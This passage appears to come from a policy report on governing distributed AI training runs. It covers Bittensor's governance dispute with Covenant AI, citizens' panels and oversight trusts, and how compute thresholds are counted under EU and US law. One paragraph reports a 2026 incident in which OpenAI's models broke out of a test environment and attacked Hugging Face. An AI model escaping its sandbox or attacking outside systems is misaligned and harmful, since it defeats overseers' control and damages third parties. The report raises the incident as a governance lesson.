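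Bittensor's developers have since removed the Senate. The mid-2026 version of Bittensor's *Governance* states that there is no voting on the blockchain, and describes a replacement that the developers have designed but not introduced. About 20 selected people could submit proposals. A proposal approved by two of the three Triumvirate members would go to a council of at most 32, with 16 seats for the owners of leading projects and 16 for the validators with the most stake. (Validators score the work that contributors submit.) The proposal would take effect unless at least 51% of the council voted against it. With every seat filled, blocking a proposal would probably take 17 votes, so neither group could do it alone.

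An earlier plan, Bittensor's roadmap of February 2026, gave the council more power. A majority of either group could have cancelled a proposal, so nine votes might have been enough, although the developers were still deciding how to count them. Each group could also have replaced one Triumvirate member every six months. Neither plan reserves any seats for the people who supply computing power. TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* reports that participation in the discussion of the new system remained limited after months of drafting.

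### Leaving and copying

Contributors without votes can still withdraw their machines. This gives the most influence to those with the most chips, as votes weighted by computing power would. Fifty individuals in the example would have to leave together to do as much damage as one firm leaving. Where newcomers keep arriving, as in Pluralis-8B, departures may have little effect. Withdrawal is also a crude way to express an opinion, since the operator may not know whether people left because of its data policy or the price of electricity.

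Contributors who leave as a group have more options if they can continue the project, which requires the weights, the code, the training text and legal permission to use them. Covenant-72B's participants had the full weights and a permissive licence, whereas an ordinary contributor to Pluralis-8B could not have continued alone. When an operator designs a run, often before contributors join, it therefore decides how easily they can copy the project.

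Even with a full copy, the 100 individuals in the example would have only 400 chips and train at 40% of the original speed at best. The operator would also keep its own copy. The contributors' threat to leave is strongest when the operator needs their machines for its next model.

For a very large run, giving contributors the right to copy the model would undermine any order to halt. Above a high compute threshold, they should therefore have stronger voting rights instead.

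### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

In April 2026, Covenant AI seriously threatened to leave Bittensor. The company ran three of the network's subnets: Templar, where it had trained Covenant-72B; Basilica, which supplied computing power; and Grail, which was for fine-tuning. Each received newly created TAO, known as emissions.

On April 9, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare called the promise that no single entity controlled the network "a lie". He accused Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder, of controlling the Triumvirate and punishing Covenant AI. The price of TAO, Bittensor's token, fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

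Steeves denied the specific accusations the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports. The table lists both accounts alongside the records an outside investigator could have requested.

| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to the three subnets | He had no power to suspend them; he sold tokens, which affected emissions as any sale would | Blockchain history of emissions, sales and Triumvirate orders |
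| He took away the team's power to moderate its channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting criticism but left the moderator role in place | The chat server's log of permission changes |
| He deprecated Covenant AI's infrastructure, in effect declaring it obsolete | He was unsure what this meant; Dare had deprecated the channels | Dated announcements, once Dare specified the infrastructure |
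| He timed large token sales to apply pressure | The sales were under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | Wallet records, and messages sent around the time of the sales |
| He controlled the Triumvirate | No direct answer in these replies | Evidence of who held each key and whether anyone had refused to sign |

Unchained reports that on the same day a new website, Tao Papers, published what it described as internal documents and blockchain evidence from several whistleblowers. The site alleged that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two key holders added their signatures within minutes, without public discussion. According to BSCN, Steeves disputed the allegations and argued that his actions were normal participation, visible on the blockchain.

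Even if the count is correct, it does not prove that Steeves controlled the other keys. A lead developer may well propose most upgrades, and the others may have reviewed the code privately before signing. The speed of their signatures would be more troubling, because it would suggest the second signature was a formality.

### What Bittensor's documents support

Dare was right that a small group controlled Bittensor. Seven weeks before the dispute, the network's roadmap described the Triumvirate as trusted developers appointed by the Foundation, said that two of the three could exercise its powers, and called the arrangement centralised. Covenant AI could have known this long before it left. The roadmap does not support the stronger claim that one man was in charge, since one key was not enough to exercise those powers.

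The roadmap also makes Steeves's explanation of the emissions plausible. Since December 2025, each subnet's share of new TAO had depended on how much TAO investors moved into or out of it. A large sale could therefore reduce Covenant AI's income without any order from the Triumvirate. Steeves may have used no special privilege, as he said, and still have cut the company's payments, as Dare said. If so, the rules allowed a wealthy holder to put financial pressure on an operator without anyone else's agreement.

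Steeves added that the three subnets were not running and were burning (destroying) nearly all their emissions, tokens that would otherwise pay contributors. If that is true, contributors had already lost most of their pay before either side went public.

Steeves later conceded part of the argument about control. He had resigned as the Foundation's chief executive in February 2026 but, according to BSCN, expected daily development to continue as before. Four months later he wrote an essay, summarised in TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, acknowledging that he still set the network's core direction with a small group of engineers. He argued that AI moves too fast for democratic decisions and planned to give up control within about 18 months. He thus confirmed that he had great influence, but not that he used it to punish Covenant AI.

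Covenant AI did not consult the people who depended on it either. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that Dare sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or $10 million, within hours of the announcement. Investors and contributors had no warning. TAO Daily writes for Bittensor's supporters, but anyone can check the two blockchain transfers it cites. None of the accounts of the dispute mentions a vote by contributors before or after the announcement.

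Most of the other subnet owners who spoke publicly sided with the network. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* quotes Will Squires, whose company runs three subnets, as saying that Steeves had funded Templar and hired its first team members. These owners knew both men, but their income depended on Bittensor.

### What an outside check could have settled

An independent certifier could have resolved much of this within a few weeks by recalculating the emissions from the public blockchain and comparing any fall with the dates of Steeves's sales. If the sales explained the whole fall, Dare's claim of a suspension would have been wrong as stated, and if a Triumvirate order explained it, Steeves's denial would have been wrong.

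The certifier could have listed who proposed and who signed each of the 41 upgrades, and how long the signatures took. The blockchain cannot show whether one person had access to several keys, so the certifier would also have had to interview the key holders separately and inspect how they stored their keys. It could then have asked for evidence that they had reviewed the code, such as comments, tests or a rejected proposal.

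Steeves's motive would have been harder to establish. He could have sold because the subnets were idle, because he was angry with Dare, or both. A rule made in advance would have been more useful than investigating his motive. Bittensor could, for example, have required its founders to announce large sales several days ahead and to stay out of decisions about projects they had invested in.

### What happened to the subnets and the rules

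The dispute also tested whether contributors could carry on without their operator. BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain services, wrote that community miners restarted all three subnets from open-source code "without a central operator". That account is at best incomplete for the training subnet. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* reports that Steeves rebuilt that subnet from scratch under a new name, four days after Covenant AI left. The code survived, but the new operator was Steeves, whom Covenant AI had accused of having too much power.

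Steeves also promised to let token holders replace a subnet's owner. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) describes the system that Bittensor introduced in July. Holders lock up a subnet's tokens and build up "conviction", a score that grows with time. Once a subnet is more than a year old, ownership can pass to the account with the highest score. Small holders can act together by crediting their scores to the same account.

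Under the July rules, a transfer required the scores of all holders together to exceed 10% of the subnet's tokens. An August change, which Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* records, required a single account to reach 18%. The score of a challenger who locks a fraction m of the tokens permanently is

c = m(1 − e^(−t/43))

where t is the number of days and 43 is the time constant that Arbos gives. A challenger with 20% of the tokens would need about 99 days to reach 18%. The current owner's score counts in full immediately.

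The system gives token holders a real sanction against an operator that abandons its subnet, but they must lock their tokens to have a say. Locking slows their exit because, under the default type of lock, about 37% of the tokens remain locked after 130 days. A contributor who sells tokens as soon as they arrive has no say.

Control of the network itself has changed less. In May, Steeves expected the new governance system that summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. In June, Taostats' *Governance* (2026) noted that the code was still unfinished, and Bittensor's list of upgrades through October does not include the new system. An August upgrade, described in Rao Foundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)*, still needed the Triumvirate's approval. Outsiders could guard against hidden changes by building the software themselves and confirming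 that it matched the published code, but they could not reject the upgrade.

### CrowdGPT and models that belong to everyone

CrowdGPT, a small project active in December 2026, trains a shared model on computers lent by volunteers. Its team says that its models belong to everyone who helped build them, which is a broader promise than Bittensor's. *Crowd-v1*, the page that accompanies the project's first model, mentions no tokens, votes or governing body.

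The page lists the author as "Vxtzq", a pseudonym that also appears as the owner of the code repository, and gives no legal name for whoever runs the project. Whoever controls that account is probably the operator under the control test, because the repository contains both the program that generates the model and the software that volunteers run. It is unclear whether the "team" includes anyone else.

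Crowd-v1 carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, copy or sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. In that sense it belongs to everyone, but a contributor who lends a computer for months has no more rights than a stranger who downloads the model. Contributors can leave and start a rival project with the same code, but they have no stated right to choose the training text, dismiss the operator or see the accounts.

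The published model also had random, untrained weights. The page describes an open model as the goal but does not commit anyone to releasing each trained version. It warns that changing the tokenizer, which divides text into pieces, would mean restarting from new random weights. The operator could therefore discard months of donated work, and nothing on the page requires it to ask the donors.

A careful volunteer would ask the operator why the page gives the model's size as about 657 million parameters in one place and 502 million in another. The listed dimensions produce the larger number, but the listed file sizes fit the smaller one. The discrepancy is probably left over from an earlier version, and volunteers can use the published checksums to check that they have the intended file.

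A project this small does not need an elected council, but it should name someone who can answer for it, state who can change the code, and promise to publish trained weights at regular intervals. Volunteers could use those weights to continue the work if the operator lost interest or took the project in a direction they disliked.

### Contributors are not the public

Better voting rules would protect contributors from the operator, and small contributors from large ones, but would do little for people outside the project. Suppose the owners of the 1,000 chips could earn $5 million by releasing their model immediately, with a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of damage to others. The expected damage is $20 million, four times the gain. But contributors who would bear almost none of the damage would do better financially by voting for release, whether the project allocated votes by person, chip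 or token.

Some contributors would vote against their own financial interest, as the individuals in the earlier example did. Tokens make this less likely, because their holders profit from good news about a model and lose money when someone raises a problem. Unchained credits Covenant-72B with a 90% rise in TAO's price in March 2026. When Dare criticised the network's governance a month later, much of the community's anger was about the losses that followed, according to TAO Daily, and even some of Dare's harshest critics thought the criticism had merit.

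Contributors may also live in different countries from the people a model affects, and they can sell their tokens before any harm becomes apparent. People who might lose their jobs to the model, or be defrauded by criminals using it, have no vote on its release and no machines to withdraw.

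## Accountability to the public: elected bodies, citizens' panels and public operators

People who neither own an operator nor lend it computers need another way to hold it to account. Democratic accountability has five parts: who must answer, to whom, for which decisions, on what information and with what consequences. An arrangement can look generous and still lack one of them. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), for example, Anthropic asked the public for its hardest questions about AI and promised to report what the company was doing about them. Anthropic thus agreed to answer to anyone, on almost any subject. But it chooses what information to give, and anyone dissatisfied with an answer can do little except stop using its products.

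### The decisions at stake

A run involves thousands of technical choices, and most of them matter little to outsiders. Four matter a great deal:

- whether to start the run
- what data to use, and what rules of behaviour to train into the model
- when to halt
- whether to release the weights

Acting on an objection costs the operator least before the run starts, when it has spent little. Someone may have to decide within minutes whether to halt a run. Releasing the weights is the only one of the four decisions that nobody can reverse.

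Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, suggest that the case for a company giving up some of its power over a decision is strongest when the decision harms or benefits third parties, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify consulting them. Releasing the weights of a very capable model meets all three conditions, because criminals can use the model to defraud people who have never used it themselves. Releasing Covenant-72B probably fails the third, since the model was only slightly better than one from 2023.

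### Democracy levels

Ovadya and colleagues also grade how far a decision has passed from a company or government to a democratic process. They modelled their scale on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Each grade applies to a single decision and is separate from the operator's certification level. The table adapts their example, about rules on AI persuasion, to the release of model weights.

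| Level | Power of the democratic process | Example: releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The operator decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A citizens' panel gives advice, and the operator does as it likes |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect by default | The operator can veto the panel's conditions only on grounds it set beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The operator must follow the panel's conditions if they are legal and feasible |
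| L4 | Starts automatically and binds | Every model above a stated capability goes to a panel before release |
| L5 | Also controls its own rules | Public bodies that check one another decide which models need a panel and how panels work |

A higher level is not always better, because an L3 process with badly informed members could commit an operator to a dangerous release. The framework therefore also covers the quality of the process, including whether the members represent the population and have time to deliberate, whether the operator can legally bind itself, and whether the public accepts the result.

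Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, shows why grades should always be tied to a specific decision. Ovadya and colleagues grade the board L4 for individual posts, where its rulings bind Meta, but L1 for general policy, where it only advises. (They add that Meta did not design the board to represent the public.) An operator could similarly let a panel decide its chatbot's tone but keep the release decision for itself.

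### Regulators, public comment and appeals

Unlike a voluntary arrangement, a regulator can fine an operator or order a halt, and courts will enforce its orders. Legislators can question the regulator's head, cut its budget or change the law, but they can seldom judge a particular run, and they work slowly. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, gave the government two months to respond. The Pluralis-8B run took 40 days, so an operator could start and finish a similar run before the government had to reply.

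Public comment lets outsiders put facts and objections on the record, though they cannot make an agency agree with them. In February 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for views on models with openly available weights. It received 332 comments and based much of its final report on them and on other consultations, according to *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

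A right of appeal gives them more power, because a court or tribunal can overturn the regulator's decision. An appeal against releasing weights is useless once people have downloaded them, so the operator should have to announce a release some weeks ahead and wait for any appeal to finish.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that people should have a continuing share in decisions and some control over the agenda. Its best example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where residents decided how to spend more than 10% of the city's budget. The chapter cites research that found less corruption and less capture of officials by private interests. But the participants, over 14,000 a year, were only about 1% of the city's 1.3 million people, and they were volunteers. People with free time or strong views are more likely to volunteer, which is the main reason for choosing participants by lot.

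### Citizens' panels

The organisers of a citizens' panel select people at random, usually adjusting the sample so that it resembles the population in age, income and other characteristics. They give the panel a question and background information, and the members hear evidence, discuss it and reach a conclusion. The conclusion is enforceable only if a law or a contract with the operator makes it so.

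AI companies have mostly tried quicker versions, in which participants don't meet. The best documented is a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275, and scored each one by

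GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s)

where GAC stands for "group-aware consensus" and P(agree | g, s) is the estimated share of opinion group g that agrees with statement s. Multiplying the shares means that a statement needs support in every group. Polis found two groups, and the cut-off was about 0.72. A statement with the support of 90% of one group and half of the other would score 0.45 and fail, although most participants agreed with it.

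This partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that such a process is a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority only if Polis identifies it as a group. If 5% of the people in each group had objected to a statement, the statement would still have scored about 0.9, and the objectors might have been the people it affected most.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%), so the public's rules did not make the model noticeably less capable. The researchers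 had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its rules.

### What followed the experiment

According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic used one of the public's rules to train a model it later released. They say the experiment arguably reached L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set its grounds for rejecting a rule beforehand, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the result.

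Anthropic did not continue in that direction. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the company now trains into its models. Its named authors, five people and "several Claude models", thank Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. Landemore, a political theorist, objects in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the millions of people who use Claude had no part in writing the document, and wants Anthropic to open the next revision to them. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a "People's AI Constitution Council" but leaves its exact form for others to work out.

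OpenAI ran a broader consultation in 2025, which was also L1. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. A model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's published rules, and the participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the participants' rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it was less willing to change its most important rules.

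Both companies asked people only about model behaviour and did not let them decide whether to start a training run, when to halt one or whether to release a model.

### Seats on the operator's board

A law could reserve board seats for groups that a model is likely to affect, such as workers in exposed occupations. Germany has a version of this for companies with more than 2,000 employees. Workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. But the chair, normally chosen by the shareholders' side, can break a tie.

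Unlike outsiders, directors can see internal documents and ask questions before a decision. One or two directors in reserved seats can't stop a release if the rest of the board wants it, so these seats would be most useful for getting information to the people affected. Confidentiality rules may prevent the directors from telling the people they represent, so the law should let them report safety concerns to the regulator. A union can elect a director, but people who might lose money to AI-assisted fraud have no comparable body.

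### Trusts and foundations

Two leading AI companies have a separate body with a public mission and real power over the board.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust of five members with no financial interest in the company, who can select and remove some of its directors through a special class of shares. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors and later three. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board, by then a board of seven, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority.

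The trustees can therefore change who runs the company, a much stronger sanction than any citizens' panel has had. But Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The public could not vote the trustees out if they approved a dangerous run. The Trust gives the board some independence from investors, but it would rate L0 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale because it involves no democratic process.

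The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has a closer link to elected officials. OpenAI needed the agreement of the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California before it could restructure in October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. The Foundation appoints the directors of the new for-profit company and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may not consider shareholders' interests, only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A committee of the Foundation's board can stop a model's release even when the company's own risk limits would allow it.

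Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. He also testified that the company had not resisted.

An incident in the summer of 2026 showed the limits of a power over releases, because it happened during testing, when there was no release to block. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, with about 700 AI agents taking part. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27, but advised that they did not need to stop it. The company resumed similar tests on July 7, after the agents had crashed an internal server. The committee also oversees model development, so it might have been able to demand earlier action, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether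 anyone had told it about the warning signs.

The coalition found other weaknesses. The committee consists of part-time board members and, as far as the public can tell, has no dedicated staff. In September 2026 every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most directors were supervising themselves. Under the conditions, OpenAI must name a second director who serves only the Foundation, and must do so within a year of the restructuring, but it had not yet named one. The duty to consider only the mission is also narrow. In an earlier assessment, Not For Private Gain regretted that the duty does not explicitly cover matters such as lobbying.

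A similar body for a large distributed training run should have the power to pause the run, and its staff should receive incident reports directly. The operator should also have to report publicly each time the body intervenes, leaving out details that would help attackers.

### Public operators

A government can also have a public body train the model. Switzerland did this with Apertus, an open model from the technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), acknowledges a grant from the centre for work on its Alps supercomputer. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a study of governments' options, reports that the arrival of Alps, with its 11,000 specialised chips, prompted the decision to build a model. The team wanted to keep control of an important technology within the country, show that developers could respect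 the rights of people whose data they used, and publish components that institutions with fewer resources could adapt.

Public funding removes the pressure to satisfy investors, and legislators can refuse to pay for the next model. Outsiders can also examine far more of Apertus than most companies disclose about their models. However, researchers and public officials made the main decisions, and neither account describes a public vote or a citizens' panel. Because the team published the weights, it also cannot withdraw the model if the public later objects.

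Public ownership can also weaken the checks on a run, because the state may own both the operator and the compute provider, as it did in Switzerland. This may be harmless for an open university project, but not for a secret model that a government trains for its police. A public operator therefore needs a regulator and an auditor outside the ministry that funds it, and it should have to register as a private company would.

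### Speed and technical competence

The usual objection to citizens' panels is that AI moves too fast for them. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes need not be slow if governments and companies invest in better ones. This claim is untested, since none of the experiments had to settle an urgent question. Landemore offers a more practical answer, in which AI systems could first consult a very large number of people and produce a draft within months. Online discussions and then national assemblies could correct the draft as time allowed.

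Even a few months is too long to wait during an emergency, so a forum post, *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, divides the work by task. Citizens are well placed to say how much risk society should accept and to judge afterwards whether officials acted properly. They can also set limits in advance on the response to a technical incident, but they are poorly placed to diagnose the incident or choose the response while it is happening. The table applies this division to the four decisions.

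| Decision | In advance | At the time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Legislature decides which runs need approval | Regulator approves or refuses | Court hears appeals |
| Data and behaviour | Panel sets principles | Operator applies them and explains exceptions | Panel examines how the model behaves |
| Halt | Panel and experts agree on what should trigger a pause | Named staff or the regulator pause the run | Panel reviews the decision |
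| Release of weights | Panel states what risk is acceptable | Regulator decides after tests and a waiting period | Panel revises the conditions for later models |

Most of the panel's work would then take place before or after a run and would not delay it.

The evidence on the public's competence is mixed. In pilots for the Anthropic experiment, participants who saw no sample statements were often confused, and the researchers eventually screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. OpenAI acknowledged that its participants judged examples in isolation, without weighing, for instance, sexual content for adults against the safety of children. Both exercises were closer to surveys than to panels. Panel members who hear from experts for several days should do better, but they would still have to rely on specialists to estimate how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack.

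### Capture

Whoever organises a panel can influence its answer. OpenAI chose the prompts that its participants saw. Huang and colleagues removed the suggestion that the AI should report illegal activity, because their model could not do this. That was reasonable for an experiment, but an operator could use the same argument to exclude an inconvenient demand. Trusts and foundations have a similar problem. Not For Private Gain reports that two people who joined both OpenAI boards in the past year run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

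Choosing panel members by lot makes it hard to influence them in advance, since nobody knows who they will be, but whoever organises the panel can still influence it through the choice of questions and witnesses. The regulator should therefore appoint an outside organiser and bill the operator, and the panel should be able to add questions and call its own experts. These measures would not help much if the operator had also captured the regulator. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* describes a friendly US Senate hearing in 2023, after which critics complained that politicians seemed happy to let AI companies write the rules.

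Landemore's consultation would run on models from the companies it might constrain. Landemore acknowledges this weakness and cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that 25 leading models often gave answers reflecting more extreme values than those of the average person in the countries surveyed. Using several companies' models would make some distortions easier to notice, but not those the models share. The organisers should publish the original answers, with names removed, so that others can check the summary against them.

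### Which country's public?

A pooled run may have an operator in one country, contributors in 20 others and users around the world, but existing arrangements give some people far more influence than others. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the OpenAI Foundation's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", but is elected only by the voters of Delaware, a state of about a million people. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's consultation lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

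Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and governments. They argue that rival countries might slow down together if each could trust that the others were doing so. They think an assembly representing the whole world might provide that trust, while evaluators who work for the companies cannot. An assembly could say what pace people want, but it would need inspectors to find out whether a secret run was under way, and members from countries that punish dissent might not speak freely.

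The idea of a global assembly has some support. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make citizens' deliberation part of international talks on AI. The European Union already holds official citizens' panels across borders. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* reports that one such panel, on democratic resilience, concluded after three sessions. That panel could make recommendations to an institution with power over all the countries involved, but a global assembly would have no such institution behind it. Landemore compares the document it might produce to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

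For now, the power to approve and halt a run has to rest with countries with authority over the operator or its main computers. Released weights reach every country, so a panel advising on release should include people from abroad, and the regulator should have to publish its reasons if it rejects their advice. A foreign government could still ban the model from its own market, but would find it very hard to stop people from downloading the weights.

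### Is ordinary law enough?

A sceptic could say that democracies already have the means to control operators, through elections, courts and laws on fraud, privacy and product safety. The public seems sympathetic to this approach. In a survey of 51,993 Americans by Anthropic (2026), 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, and 47% put legal liability for harm among the three best ways to make AI serve humanity. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use the technology, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

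The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that existing British law leaves gaps. Many laws may apply to AI, but no single body coordinates them, and some people who suffer harm cannot get redress. Developers also have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. Parliament could fix these problems with better laws, so they are not an argument for citizens' panels in particular.

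Ovadya and colleagues argue that regulation alone would be too slow, because developers know more about their models and can act sooner. They add that some governments are undemocratic and that AI companies operate beyond any one government's reach. These are good reasons for developers to consult the public voluntarily, but a company can drop a voluntary process when it becomes inconvenient, and none of the experiments so far has been binding.

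A more basic weakness of liability is that an operator cannot pay for harm that exceeds its assets. If a start-up with $20 million released a model that caused $2 billion of damage, its victims could recover at most 1% of their losses. The threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter the start-up, since it could not lose more than it had. The public therefore needs some control before the release. For the largest runs, that means a regulator that can refuse permission, within limits that a citizens' panel has helped to set.

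## Compute thresholds: what to count, and where existing laws draw the line

A regulator that requires approval only for the largest training runs has to identify them, preferably before they begin. Most existing laws do this by training compute, giving the operator extra duties once a run passes a set number of FLOP. These laws define the threshold clearly but are much less specific about how to count compute when the work takes place at many sites, some of which drop out or produce results that nobody uses.

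### Adding up every site and stage

The formula 6ND works for a distributed run as long as D includes the text that every site and contributor processed. If the run has several stages, the operator adds them together:

C = 6 Σ NₖDₖ

where Nₖ is the number of active parameters in stage k, and Dₖ is the number of tokens that all the sites together processed in that stage. Limits on single clusters can miss work divided among sites, so the total has to cover the whole run.

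The recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain how to read the law, count any computing meant to improve a model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text that a model writes). California's SB 53 likewise counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. Under either law, Covenant AI would have to add the compute for the chat training it did outside the network to the compute for the pooled stages. The table does this with the token counts that Lidin and colleagues published.

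| Stage of Covenant-72B | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main phase | 1.09 trillion | 4.71 × 10²³ |
| Final, richer mixture of text | 14.2 billion | 0.06 × 10²³ |
| Chat training | 14.8 billion | 0.06 × 10²³ |
| Total | 1.12 trillion | 4.83 × 10²³ |

Compute is harder to count in reinforcement learning, where the model generates many answers, a program scores them, and training favours the better ones. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way with more than 800 nodes, and Epoch AI reports that the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as the machines updating the weights. An operator that counted only the updates would report a fifth of the total. The answers are in effect synthetic data, so the EU's wording supports counting the compute used to generate them as well.

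INTELLECT-2 also began from QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training QwQ-32B almost certainly took far more compute than Prime Intellect added. A register should list inherited compute on a separate line. Otherwise it would either attribute Alibaba's work to Prime Intellect or leave out the source of most of INTELLECT-2's abilities.

### Work that never reaches the model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published the most detailed public rules for counting training compute. Its *Measuring Training Compute* recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches, because the final model does not explicitly include what they learned. It also leaves out calculations that a computer repeats only to save memory. If developers train several models independently, combine them and then train the result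 further, all the compute counts towards one model. Models that only work side by side, such as a chatbot and its safety filter, count separately.

In a pooled run, much of the discarded work comes from contributors. In the Covenant-72B run, Gauntlet accepted updates from an average of 16.9 of 24.4 peers per round. The published token count probably covers only accepted updates. If so, and if the rejected peers did as much computation as the others, counting their work would raise the total to about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

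In the Teutonic-I contest, each winning model started from the previous champion, so the compute used for all 203 winning challenges counts, but not the compute used for the 1,960 unsuccessful ones. The organisers may not know how much compute the winners used, and would have to require each challenger to report it with its submission.

Leaving out discarded work makes sense if the total is meant to predict what a model can do. It makes less sense if the total is meant to measure an operator's resources, and operators do learn from failed experiments which settings to use next time. The operator also decides which work counts as discarded. The Forum's members have an interest in a low count, and its rules would let them report only the best variant of each base model every six months. A regulator could accept the Forum's total for the threshold and still ask operators to report discarded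 compute separately.

### Formulas, chips and number formats

An operator can estimate compute from the model, using 6ND, or from the hardware. For the hardware estimate, the Frontier Model Forum multiplies the total chip-days by the chip's peak speed. The European Commission's guidelines also allow both methods, but their hardware formula multiplies this result by the share of peak speed that the chips achieve.

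That extra factor makes a large difference. NVIDIA gives the B200 chip a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. If each of the 16.9 accepted peers in the Covenant-72B run used exactly eight B200s, the chips together could have reached 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The run's actual speed, by the 6ND rule, was about 7 × 10¹⁶. A peak-speed estimate would therefore give roughly 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the formula's result.

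Number formats widen the gap. Chips work faster with numbers that take up less space, and a B200 is about twice as fast with 8 bits as with 16. The Forum recommends counting every operation the same, whatever its precision, and SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations". The 6ND total is the same in either format, but a peak-speed estimate for the same run would double to about 4.3 × 10²⁴ with 8 bits. The difference may grow with newer hardware. In a forum comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov puts NVIDIA's Rubin chips at 4.4 times as fast with 8 bits as with 16.

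Operators of pooled runs should use the formula, since their contributors may own several kinds of chip and use them with varying efficiency. The hardware figure is still useful as a check. If it is lower than the formula's total, the operator would need to explain the discrepancy, because no chip can exceed its peak speed.

The Forum accepts simplifications that together change the compute total by less than 5%, while the Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. An operator that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the Commission could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's higher threshold. Operators that close to a threshold should have to assume they will cross it.

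### The legal lines

The table lists the thresholds in force or about to take effect, with one that the United States has abandoned.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Technical documents, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notice to the Commission, model testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
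| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection; above $500 million in revenue, also a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶, with revenue above $500 million | Ownership statement, safety framework |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and test results |

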